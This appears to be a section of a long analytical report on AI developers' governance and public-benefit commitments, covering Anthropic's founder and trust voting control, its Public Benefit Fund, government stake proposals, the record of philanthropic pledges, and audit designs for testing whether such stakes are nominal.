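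The founders' joint Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes, and each founder also owns Class A shares that carry about 1.6% of all votes after the offering. Together, the founders' shares carry roughly 61%, which leaves about 39% for everyone else. But the founders can vote their own shares differently from the joint one.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, though some decisions need more. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. If there is no majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

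The arrangement ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. The company then has 450 days before it takes back the share without payment, so the founders' majority could last about a year and a half after the group shrinks. If exactly three founders remain, two of them could direct most of the votes indefinitely. The trust keeps its own share when the founders' share ends.

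Fulfilling their charitable pledges would not reduce the founders' control much. They own about 9% of the company, and giving away 80% of that would leave them with less than 2%, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a safeguard the trust's designers included so that a supermajority of stockholders could act against the trustees. The required majority would rise over time, because the company would have more experience with the arrangement and more powerful technology would call for a firmer commitment. The designers called the trust a "modest experiment" in pursuing both profit and the public good.

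Critics thought this safeguard might leave the trust with very little power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published in 2024, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the company had not published the details. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A later academic paper rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026), but also noted that investors could terminate the arrangement by supermajority.

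The charter that loops examined in October had no clause letting stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. Loops inferred that the override was in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust could appoint. Loops hoped that the listing would make both documents public, in which case they would probably appear among the exhibits.

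The listing also changed who would have to cooperate to overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can do so together. Non-founder employees receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and vote only on certain limited matters. The votes these shares carry are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, and the class disappears when the Class F share does.

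The trust's durability depends heavily on the exact majorities required. If a simple majority of each group is enough, four founders and the employees who have pledged the most could override five trustees. If each group needs something close to unanimity, the trust could survive most disputes. To find out which is true, a verifier has to read the amendment clauses in the charter and the trust agreement together, because a high threshold in one gives little protection if the other has a lower one.

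Moving this power from investors to insiders protects the trust from shareholders who want more profit, but does less to protect it from the managers it is supposed to supervise. Employees depend on those managers for their jobs, so their judgment is not very independent. However, people who have pledged most of their shares to charity have less money at stake than an ordinary investor, and many of them presumably joined because they cared about the mission.

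### What Anthropic says in defence

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders could turn down a profitable but dangerous project without fear that shareholders would replace them. Anthropic also warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of their shares.

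Anthropic defends the trust on different grounds. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, it stressed that the trustees have no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees without shares gain nothing from a higher share price. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The trustees' independence doesn't show that they have used their power, though. The most useful evidence would be the trust appointing or removing a director against the founders' wishes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure, so such a disagreement may occur. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he regards it as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

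The reasons for the two arrangements also conflict. Founder control makes sense if the founders will protect the mission, while the trust makes sense if the mission may need protection from them. Having both is defensible as insurance, but if founders and employees can remove the trust, that insurance fails when the founders are the problem.

### Shares that the company gave to itself

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the contribution of 5% of the shares still needed stockholders' approval. Anthropic had made the contribution by the time of the final prospectus. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the prospectus, gives the amount as 846,840,960 Class N shares. The completed contribution implies that stockholders approved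 it, but doesn't show by what margin.

The 5% is calculated from the number of shares on 30 June 2026, assuming everyone entitled to shares had already received them. Anthropic has since issued more shares in the offering and a private sale alongside it, from which it expected to keep about $117 billion. If all the buyers paid $83 a share, it issued roughly 1.4 billion new shares, and the fund's portion has fallen to about 4.5%. The fund did not lose value, because the buyers paid full price for the new shares.

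Anthropic owns all of the fund, which is a limited liability company. A company that owns its own shares has no claim on anybody else, so American accounting rules do not count a subsidiary's shares in its parent as outstanding in the group's accounts. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a business it controls, and Class N shares have no ordinary votes in any case. The contribution was worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price, but in the group's accounts it is an internal transfer.

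Value leaves the company only at a later step.

| Step | What the public has | Effect on the group's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives the fund shares | Nothing yet | No expense, and the shares are not outstanding |
| The fund sells shares to investors | Nothing yet | More cash and more outstanding shares |
| The fund gives shares to an independent charity | Shares that the charity can sell or vote | An expense at the market price |
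| The fund gives away cash | The cash | An expense, and less cash |

Shares that go to an unaffiliated charity generally become Class A shares, so the charity also gains votes. If the fund sold the shares first, it would receive cash, but the cash would still belong to Anthropic's group until the fund spent it.

The third and fourth steps give outsiders a useful signal. If the fund gave away a tenth of its shares at $90 each, the gift would add an expense of about $7.6 billion, more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An expense that large would be hard to miss in the quarterly accounts, but it might also tempt a management team worried about reported profits to delay the gift.

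Anthropic chose a limited liability company over a tax-exempt charity because it wanted more freedom in how to give. The fund could make large donations to nonprofits, or pay money directly to groups of people such as workers who have lost income because of AI. The company promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Outsiders will have less information about the fund because it does not have to file the yearly tax return that revealed what the OpenAI Foundation owned and gave away.

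Until the board approves separate rules for the fund, it decides every distribution. After that, four managers will take over: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that works on health care in poorer countries, and has chaired the Long-Term Benefit Trust since June 2023. He brings experience that the founders lack, but he would be helping to manage a subsidiary while chairing the trust that appoints most of the parent's directors, and his own charity might be a natural recipient of the money. The fund's rules will need to deal with these conflicts.

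Nobody outside Anthropic yet has a right to any of these shares, so headlines that described them as given away were premature. The fund resembles a reserve that the board has earmarked for the public and can distribute without asking stockholders to create the shares again. By the definitions used here, it is not a sham, because Anthropic openly described it as its own subsidiary.

### Working the top-up

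The board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises by half. The October announcement left two things unclear. It did not disclose the baseline, and a 50% rise could mean 50% of the baseline each time or 50% above the previous step. The final prospectus settled both, according to 日本時事新聞. The baseline is the offer price of $83, and each step is 50% above the last one. The number of top-ups available at a share price *P* is therefore the whole number *n* in

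$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln (P/83)}{\ln 1.5} \right\rfloor$$

The difference between the two readings grows quickly.

| Share price | Multiple of $83 | Top-ups, each step 50% above the last | Top-ups, each step $41.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $186.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| $332 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| $421 | 5.07 | 4 | 8 |

At four times the offer price, the fund could have received 5% plus three top-ups of 2%, or 11%. On the other reading, it would have received 17%. Even 11% is slightly too high, because each top-up adds to the total number of shares. If each top-up equals 2% of the shares outstanding at the time, the fund ends with about 10.5%, before any other new issues.

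The closing price must be above the step on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average of the last ten closing prices before the contribution must also be above it. Trading began on 19 November, so the board could not make a first top-up before about April 2027. The price was a little over $90 when Rao sold his shares, so it would also have to rise by more than a third.

Anthropic's prospectus names the share price as the measure, which avoids the ambiguity in OpenAI's two descriptions of its warrant.

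Anthropic compares the top-up with executive pay. Technology companies often give managers more shares as the company's value rises, and Anthropic would give those shares to the public instead. The most important difference for a verifier is that a manager whose contract promises shares at a certain price can sue if they do not arrive, whereas the board decides on each top-up to the fund separately, and "up to 2%" allows it to give nothing. The board could lawfully decline to make even the first top-up, which would be worth around $45 billion.

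If the directors appointed by the trust hold most of the occupied seats, they could approve a top-up that the founders opposed. Even then, the shares would go to a fund that three founders will help to manage.

### Does a fifth of the company serve the public?

Anthropic said in October that roughly 20% of its shares were dedicated to the public good. The figure includes the fund, the founders' and employees' pledges, and the shares the company adds to employees' gifts. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of employees take part in the matching programme.

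Anthropic has not published a full calculation, but its holders' table and later estimates allow a rough reconstruction. The seven founders held about 1.70 billion shares before the offering, including some options and shares they will receive later, and 80 per cent of that is 1.36 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises estimates by the news site TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch valued the employees' own pledges at about $23 billion, or roughly 240 million shares at $95 each.

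| Part | Shares | Portion of the June total | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | Contributed, but to the company's own subsidiary |
| Founders' 80% pledges | 1,358 million | 8.0% | Voluntary and revocable |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | 1.4% | Depends on employees carrying them out |
| Company matching | Over 550 million | 3.2% | Owed under the programme when employees give |
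| Total | About 3.0 billion | 17.7% | |

The total is close to the company's "roughly 20%". Gifts already made and a smaller share count that left out options could each explain some of the gap. The portion is nearer 16% of the larger share count after the listing. The claim is therefore a fair rounding of what people intended in October, but "dedicated" is a strong word for most of it.

The founders' pledges are the largest of these commitments and the least secure. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes them as statements of intention that each founder may withdraw, and says the timing, size and recipients of the gifts will depend on personal circumstances, taxes and the market. It also lists the gifts as a risk to investors, because charities that sell large numbers of shares could push the price down. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth $280 million. That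 was about 1.4% of each founder's holding, well within the 20% they had not pledged.

The matching programme creates a firmer obligation. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give, and one for each share that newer employees give. TechCrunch estimates $53 billion in matching against $23 billion in pledges, which implies that most of the pledged value qualifies for the higher rate. If an employee keeps the shares, the charity also loses the match, which gives the employee a reason to complete the gift but not a legally enforceable duty to do so.

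### What has left the company so far

Anthropic has already recorded an expense for its matching programme, but not for the fund. The expense was $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of the company's operating costs. Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares between January and March and almost 28 million more after 30 September. The total of about 58.6 million shares is roughly 0.3% of the company and was worth $4.9 billion at the offer price.

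Matching shares can go to donor-advised funds, according to UA.News. The shares then leave Anthropic permanently, but the money may stay in the account for years until the donor recommends a grant. An outsider would need to see the fund's grants as well as the share issue to know whether an operating charity had received anything. Employees choose the causes, and so decide what counts as "the public good". TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to groups connected with AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good.

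The Public Benefit Fund's record is harder to assess because other gifts get mixed up with it. UA.News describes a $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on workers as the fund's first, but Anthropic said in its October announcement that it had already committed that money, and presented the fund as a way to go further. Anthropic has also given $50 million to the city of San Francisco, and a company representative told TechCrunch that none of it came from the fund. Neither sum is evidence that any of the fund's 847 million shares have reached anyone outside the company.

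## Public statements without a binding document, and the record of earlier giving pledges

Anthropic described its fund in a prospectus that investors can sue over. Four other plans for sharing AI wealth appeared in 2026 without a document binding their proponents: an OpenAI proposal that became public through unnamed sources, remarks by President Donald Trump, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and a post by Elon Musk. This section describes their status as of early December.

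| | OpenAI's proposal | Trump's remarks | Sanders's bill | Musk's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 5% of each leading developer | Unspecified | 50% of each large AI company | One SpaceX share per child |
| New or existing shares | Unspecified | Unspecified | New | Existing, his own |
| Who bears the cost | Depends on whose shares | Depends on the deal | All existing owners | Musk |
| Votes | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, cast by a commission | Unspecified |
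| Limits on sale | Unspecified | Unspecified | Payouts may not force a sale | Unspecified |
| Holder | A public fund | Undecided | A fund in the Treasury | Children, by an unknown route |
| Status | No agreement | No deal with OpenAI or Anthropic | Not passed, lapses in January 2027 | Due in 2027 |

### OpenAI's 5%

The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of its shares through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. According to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, which summarises the report, Sam Altman had discussed the idea with Trump and two cabinet members and wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give similar stakes. Two unnamed people described the talks as early, and OpenAI declined to comment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives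 a range of 1% to 5%.

OpenAI has publicly endorsed only a more general idea. In April it proposed a public fund that would invest in AI developers and infrastructure and pay the returns to citizens, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). Because the fund would buy its shares, the proposal does not commit OpenAI to giving any away. Any formal plan would probably also need congressional approval.

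The 5% stake would be worth about $125 for each person in the United States at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, or about $205 at the $1.4 trillion valuation it has since sought from investors. The source of the shares matters more than either figure. If they came from the OpenAI Foundation, as campaigners who reviewed OpenAI's compliance feared might happen, the foundation would give up more than a fifth of its stake and the other investors would give up nothing. The public would gain little, because the shares would move from a charity that serves humanity to a fund that serves Americans, yet OpenAI could truthfully announce that Americans owned 5% of the company.

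Outsiders could detect this by comparing the foundation's shareholding before and after, but its last tax return took eleven months to appear. The California attorney general might not learn of it much sooner, because the memorandum does not require 21 days' notice of a gift of ordinary shares. His general powers over charitable assets would still apply.

The government might also get no say over the board. OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval before it issues most kinds of shares that vote on directors, and nobody has reported whether the proposal includes such votes.

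### What Trump means by a partner

Trump told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him describing arrangements in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". When TIME later asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A person familiar with the matter had said in July that Anthropic was not discussing a government stake.

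Most recently, Trump said in a CNBC interview on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in the chip maker Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

Trump pointed to Intel as a model. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chip maker and received no seat on its board. Intel announced that the government would vote with the board on most matters. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion by late October. The government has substantial economic rights but very little control, and no individual citizen has a claim on the gain, so "partner" overstates the public's position.

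Trump's officials have disagreed about who should hold any AI shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* cites a Semafor report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into "Trump accounts", the new federal investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Adults would get nothing from the Trump accounts, and the benefits of a sovereign wealth fund would depend on what a future Congress or president did with the money.

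A government stake would also make promises harder to police. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that the government would be a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". An official who punished a developer for breaking a commitment might reduce the value of the government's own shares. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington's portfolio has many dealmakers and no chief investment officer, so it isn't clear who would keep the records.

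### The Sanders bill

The bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is the plan least likely to happen, but it has by far the most detailed terms. It would make companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales pay a tax in shares. It settles a question that OpenAI's proposal leaves open by requiring each company to issue new shares until the government holds half of the total. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion, halving every existing owner's percentage. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from roughly 22% to 11%, because the bill makes no exception for charities.

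Each time a company issued shares to anyone else, including employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund, so that it could not dilute the public stake later. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to raise the government's stake to 60%.

The government's shares would match the existing ones class by class. Read literally, this would give the fund a copy of the special share through which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, and as many of OpenAI's Class N shares as the foundation has. The bill is meant to increase public control, but it would then halve the voting power of the two bodies that already exist to protect the public's interest. The drafters may not have intended this, and an exemption could fix it.

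Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes, and the president would choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders. They would have to publish all their votes at least quarterly, which is more than Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation has to do. With exactly half of the ordinary votes, they could block a proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. That fits Sanders's aim of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

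The payments are less certain than the votes. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the first annual payment at more than $1,000 a person, based on a 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund, or about $350 billion a year. But the bill only authorises the payout. Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend it on health care or housing instead of checks.

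Sanders expects dividends to cover the fund's payments. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, though the bill's wording is narrower and bars only payouts that "require the sale" of shares. Companies pay dividends on all their shares, so they would have to distribute about $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. That is roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in dividends in 2025. Nvidia and other chip makers covered by the bill are very profitable, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing money.

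Sanders's office also claims that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but those shares would lose value along with everyone else's, and the payout would fall too.

The bill had not advanced by July, and TAG24 gives it "virtually no chance" of passing. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

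### A SpaceX share for every child

On 19 October Musk promised on X that in 2027 each child in America would get "one of my SpaceX shares". The word "my" indicates that he would give his own shares, which would not dilute other shareholders. Based on about 73 million children in the country and that day's closing price of $147.96, the Los Angeles Times valued the pledge at close to $11 billion. Because he promised shares rather than a dollar amount, the value will change with the share price. At the June peak of around $225, it would have been more than $16 billion.

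Musk can easily afford the SpaceX shares he pledged to America's children. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges a SpaceX Share to Every Kid in America* puts his holding at more than 6.4 billion shares, so the gift would take about 1.1% of them. He has not explained which children qualify, whether citizenship matters, or how the shares would reach them. He also has not said whether the shares would carry votes, though votes would make little practical difference with half a percent of the company split among 73 million children.

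Trump accounts are one possible way to deliver the gift, but they would change what the child receives. Money in these accounts must go into an index fund that tracks the stock market, and the child cannot withdraw it before turning 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Michael and Susan Dell pledge a historic $6.25 billion* (2025). Unless the rules allowed an exception, someone would have to sell the SpaceX share and buy the index fund. The child would then own about $150 of the fund instead of the stake in SpaceX that Musk had promised.

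The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Distribute a Financial Gift* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Musk cannot sell or trade most of his stock until June 2027. A delay until the second half of 2027 would therefore not prove that he had abandoned the plan. If he has transferred no shares by the end of December 2027, he will have missed his own deadline.

Few promises by AI developers have a deadline that clear. This promise also has recipients who would notice if nothing came, like the Indonesian villagers who knew what wages they were owed. But the recipients could do little about it, because American courts do not normally enforce a promise of a gift to an individual who gave nothing in return and did not rely on the promise.

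Other donors have made specific promises in simple announcements. Michael and Susan Dell promised $250 each to 25 million children aged 10 or under in areas where the median family income is at most $150,000. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised one share each to more than two million children aged 11 to 17 in poorer areas. An outsider could check either promise against the deposits.

Musk's earlier giving is a reason to ask who receives the shares. In 2021 he offered to sell Tesla stock if the UN's World Food Programme could explain how $6 billion would solve world hunger. Weeks later he gave away Tesla shares worth $5.7 billion, and a tax filing eventually showed that they went to his own foundation. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the foundation had paid out $421 million less than the law required for 2023, though foundations have another year to make up a shortfall.

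### How often donors kept earlier pledges

Musk also signed the Giving Pledge, which is the best source of data on what happens to promises like these. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010. The billionaires who sign it promise to give most of their wealth to charity, while they are alive or in their wills. The organisers call it a moral commitment and not a legal contract.

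*The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a study by the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, followed the American signatories. Of the 22 who had died, 8 had given away at least half of their wealth. Among the living original signatories, only John and Laura Arnold had done so. Thirty-two of the 57 original individuals and couples were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation.

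The 8 out of 22 figure is the most useful because the pledge's only deadline is death. The sample is small, and the researchers could not see every bequest. Still, about a third is a sobering rate for people who promised in public, and it is the nearest thing to a base rate for the revocable pledges of Anthropic's founders. The founders promised more (80% of their shares) and are much younger than most of the signatories who died.

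The study also estimated that the original signatories had given $206 billion, of which about 80%, or $164 billion, went to private foundations, often their own. Foundations must normally pay out 5% of their assets a year, so a large gift can take decades to reach a clinic or school.

Companies' pledges have been harder to track. Before Google listed its shares in 2004, its founders promised staff time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" for philanthropy. The company later set aside 3 million shares, about 1% of the total, to give away over a period of up to 20 years. It put $90 million into a foundation in 2005 and then worked mainly through Google.org, a division of the company.

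Whether Google kept the promise depends partly on when the shares are valued. Three million shares were worth about $900 million in late 2005, when the price was around $300. Two share splits have since turned each share into 40, and the price was again a little over $300 at the end of 2025, so the same stake would then have been worth about $36 billion. A gift of $1 billion would have met the promise at the 2005 value but fallen $35 billion short at the 2025 value. The phrase "in some form" also lets the company decide what counts.

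Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised in 2015 to give 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, over their lifetimes. They used a limited liability company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, as Anthropic has for its fund. Facebook told investors that Zuckerberg planned to sell or give away no more than $1 billion of stock a year for the first three years and would keep control of the company. By late 2025 the couple had put about $4 billion into basic science, while Zuckerberg's fortune had passed $200 billion. They are in their early forties, so they have not broken the pledge. But the organisation has ended most of its work on social causes, such as housing and immigration, to concentrate on science, and people who had expected that money had no claim to it.

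In August 2021, about fifteen months after the murder of George Floyd, The Washington Post reported that the 50 largest American public companies had pledged $49.5 billion toward racial equality. More than 90% of that, $45.2 billion, was in loans and investments from which the companies could profit, and more than half of the $45.2 billion was in mortgages. Only $4.2 billion was in grants. Thirty-seven companies confirmed that they had paid out at least $1.7 billion by then.

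That last figure makes the record look worse than it was, because some of the promises ran for five years. JPMorgan Chase, which made one of the largest, later reported that it had deployed or committed nearly $29 billion of its $30 billion by the end of 2022. But that is the bank's own count, and a mortgage that the borrower repays with interest is not a gift. Anyone adding up AI developers' promises would also need to separate loans from gifts.

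### Why the answer is rarely simple

When a donor's shares rise in value, even large gifts can look small relative to her wealth. Suppose a founder has $10 billion, gives away 5% of her wealth at the start of each year, and earns 12% a year on the rest. After 15 years she has given $12 billion and still has $25 billion. Her gifts equal 120% of her wealth when she made the promise, but only 32% of her gifts and remaining wealth combined, well short of half.

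Either measure is reasonable, but if a pledge doesn't name one, each side can choose the one it prefers. A percentage of shares is better in this respect than a dollar amount because its value grows with the company. The pledge still needs a date for counting the shares, since later issues and splits change the total.

Long deadlines also make pledges hard to check. A promise to give during one's lifetime cannot be broken until the donor dies, and by then the reporters who covered it may have forgotten it. A will can also leave the money to a family foundation, and the public must then wait again to see whether it is given away.

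A donor who gives through a limited liability company can keep much of that giving private, because the company publishes no yearly tax return. Experts in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News noted that such a company is also exempt from the 5% payout rule for private foundations. The donor can list the company's grants voluntarily, but outsiders then see only what the donor chooses to disclose.

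### The case for leaving donors free

In 2015, Zuckerberg defended his choice of a limited liability company by arguing that it gives up the immediate tax benefit of a foundation in return for the flexibility to invest in businesses and take part in policy debates as well as make grants. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told the Associated Press that such a company could also pay individuals in ways that an ordinary charity could not. That would be useful if AI suddenly put many people out of work, because a fund tied to a fixed list of charities might be unable to send them money.

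The Giving Pledge's staff called the Institute for Policy Studies' findings misleading, saying they relied on incomplete data and left out some kinds of giving. The staff also credited the pledge with making large gifts more normal, which is plausible but hard to test. The complaint about foundations is weaker for the Gates Foundation, which has received a large part of the signatories' money. Gates has announced that it will spend about $200 billion and close by 2045.

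MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, is the best evidence that donors can give quickly when no contract requires them to. She signed the Giving Pledge in 2019 and has since given more than $26 billion directly to charities, without a large foundation and mostly without conditions on how they spend it. For several years critics complained that outsiders could not follow her money. In 2022 she opened a public database of her gifts, so anyone can now ask a listed charity whether the money arrived.

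## How audits, disclosure and trusts can be designed to expose a nominal arrangement

Tracing a stake in an AI developer takes more work than calling a charity listed in MacKenzie Scott's database, because the stake's value depends on several documents and can change whenever the company raises money. The procedure below arranges the earlier tests and cases in an order that an accountant, a state official or a patient journalist could follow.

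### A check in six steps

1. Collect the instruments. The checker asks for the company's charter, the trust deed or the foundation's bylaws, the agreement that transferred the shares, and every loan, warrant, proxy and services contract between the two sides. She also lists any documents that these mention and nobody will produce. For OpenAI, that list would start with the warrant contract and the Support and Services Agreement.
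2. Rebuild the share register. She adds options, warrants, convertible notes and shares reserved for staff to the shares already issued, and notes any loan, proxy, buy-back right or hedge beside the holder's entry. The company and the holder then each sign a statement that no other agreements exist, so hiding one takes two false statements.
3. Model the payout. She works out what the holder could take away if the company did poorly, moderately well and extremely well.
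4. Trace the cash and shares. She follows each transfer from the company to the holder and on to the final recipient. She then picks some recipients at random and asks what arrived and whether any of it went back. Money that has stopped at a subsidiary or a donor-advised fund goes on a separate line.
5. Look for a disagreement. She asks when the holder last voted against the board, refused consent or removed a director, and what happened next.
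6. Repeat the check every year with the same definitions, and publish what changed. A share issue, a stock market listing or a new loan should trigger an extra check.

The payout model needs three outcomes because a term that does no harm in one can take everything in another. A loan from the issuer wipes out the holder if the company does badly, while a right to buy the shares back at cost matters only if the company does well. OpenAI's warrant pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold. The checker can express each result as a percentage:

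$$\text{Pass-through}=\frac{\text{what the holder could take away}}{\text{announced percentage}\times\text{value of the company}}$$

An ordinary stake that the holder can sell freely has a pass-through of about 100% in every outcome.

The search for a disagreement is the hardest step to interpret, because a voting record with no dissent can mean obedience or honest agreement. A dated log of requests, objections and refusals would help to tell these apart, so the holder should start one on the day it receives the shares.

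### Two kinds of professional report

Outsiders often can't see the contracts or bank records, but they can read a report by an accountant who has. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that accountants in many countries follow, and two of them suit ownership and benefit-sharing commitments.

The simpler kind of report follows the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). The accountant carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the results without giving an opinion. Any other accountant who followed the same procedures should get equivalent results, so the IAASB accepts verbs such as "trace", "confirm" and "recalculate" and warns against "certify" and "verify". Judging whether costs are "reasonable" would not qualify as a procedure, because accountants could disagree.

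For a trust that holds shares in an AI developer, the list might include these procedures:

- Confirm the number of shares with the firm that keeps the company's register.
- Inspect every agreement between the company and the trust, and list each clause that creates a loan, a proxy, a buy-back right or a need for consent.
- Recalculate the balance of any loan.
- Trace each payment above $100,000 from the trust's bank account to its recipient.

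The accountant could then report that the trust held 10% of the shares, owed the company $14.7 billion and had paid nothing to anyone. She would have to leave readers to judge whether the stake was nominal. She would also have to state that she makes no claim about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have uncovered more.

If the list of procedures leaves out loans, a company can get a report that shows no problems with a worthless stake. An accountant must turn down the work if she knows that the procedures don't suit its purpose, for instance because the client chose them to bias readers, but she may not know about the loans.

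A client who wants an accountant's opinion needs a report under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The accountant compares a statement, such as "the trust owns 10% of the company", with written criteria and gives one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, she gives her opinion on whether the statement meets the criteria. For limited assurance, she does less work and reports only whether she found anything that made her believe the statement was materially wrong.

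Whether an audit exposes a nominal arrangement depends on its criteria. ISAE 3000 requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. For ownership, a criterion that the trust could sell the shares today and keep the proceeds after paying its debts, and that it votes without anyone's consent, would be better than one that it appears on the share register. The South African scorecard's net value formula can serve as a model for the financial part, if the checker also deducts the effect of any buy-back right.

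ISAE 3000 treats omissions as misstatements, so a company that left out the loan would fail criteria that covered debts. It also requires the accountant to refuse an engagement if the client restricts the work so much that she expects to reach no conclusion. Her opinion still would not show whether the original promise was generous, or whether the trustees would stand up to the company in a crisis.

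An opinion makes most sense in the first year and after any change in terms. In between, a fixed list of checks on payments and share counts makes more sense. Valuing a warrant would also require an outside expert. The IAASB (2026) has amended both standards' provisions on using such experts, effective from mid-December.

### Who chooses and pays the accountant

ISAE 3000 requires the firm doing the work to be independent. ISRS 4400 requires this only if a law or the contract does, so the contract should require it. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests adding terms under which a body outside the company chooses the firm, the company pays a fixed fee into an account it doesn't control, and a second firm repeats a random sample of the work.

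Under ISRS 4400, the client can be a regulator instead of the company under examination. The regulator and the accountant can then agree on the procedures without telling the company which payments they will sample. The contract should also allow the accountant to report breaches to officials, because a duty of confidentiality might otherwise stop her.

California's agreement with OpenAI lets the attorney general hire experts, but only for major transactions. No outside body is in a position to choose an accountant for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is not independent enough to do so, because its chair is due to become one of the fund's managers.

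A developer could commit itself to such checks without new legislation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its stockholders. But its charter or bylaws may require it to report every year, publish its reports and obtain certification from a third party. A clause that named the six steps and the type of accountant's report would make a voluntary check mandatory.

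Stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation board's duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. OpenAI is unlisted, so at a valuation of $852 billion the plaintiffs would need about $17 billion of stock. The people the company is supposed to benefit can't sue on this ground unless they own shares, and directors owe them no duty under the provision.

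### Why a purpose trust needs an enforcer

In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take a dishonest trustee to court. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so English judges were long unwilling to uphold one unless it was charitable. Sir William Grant ruled in 1804 in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* that "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." For charities, that person is usually a public official such as the attorney general.

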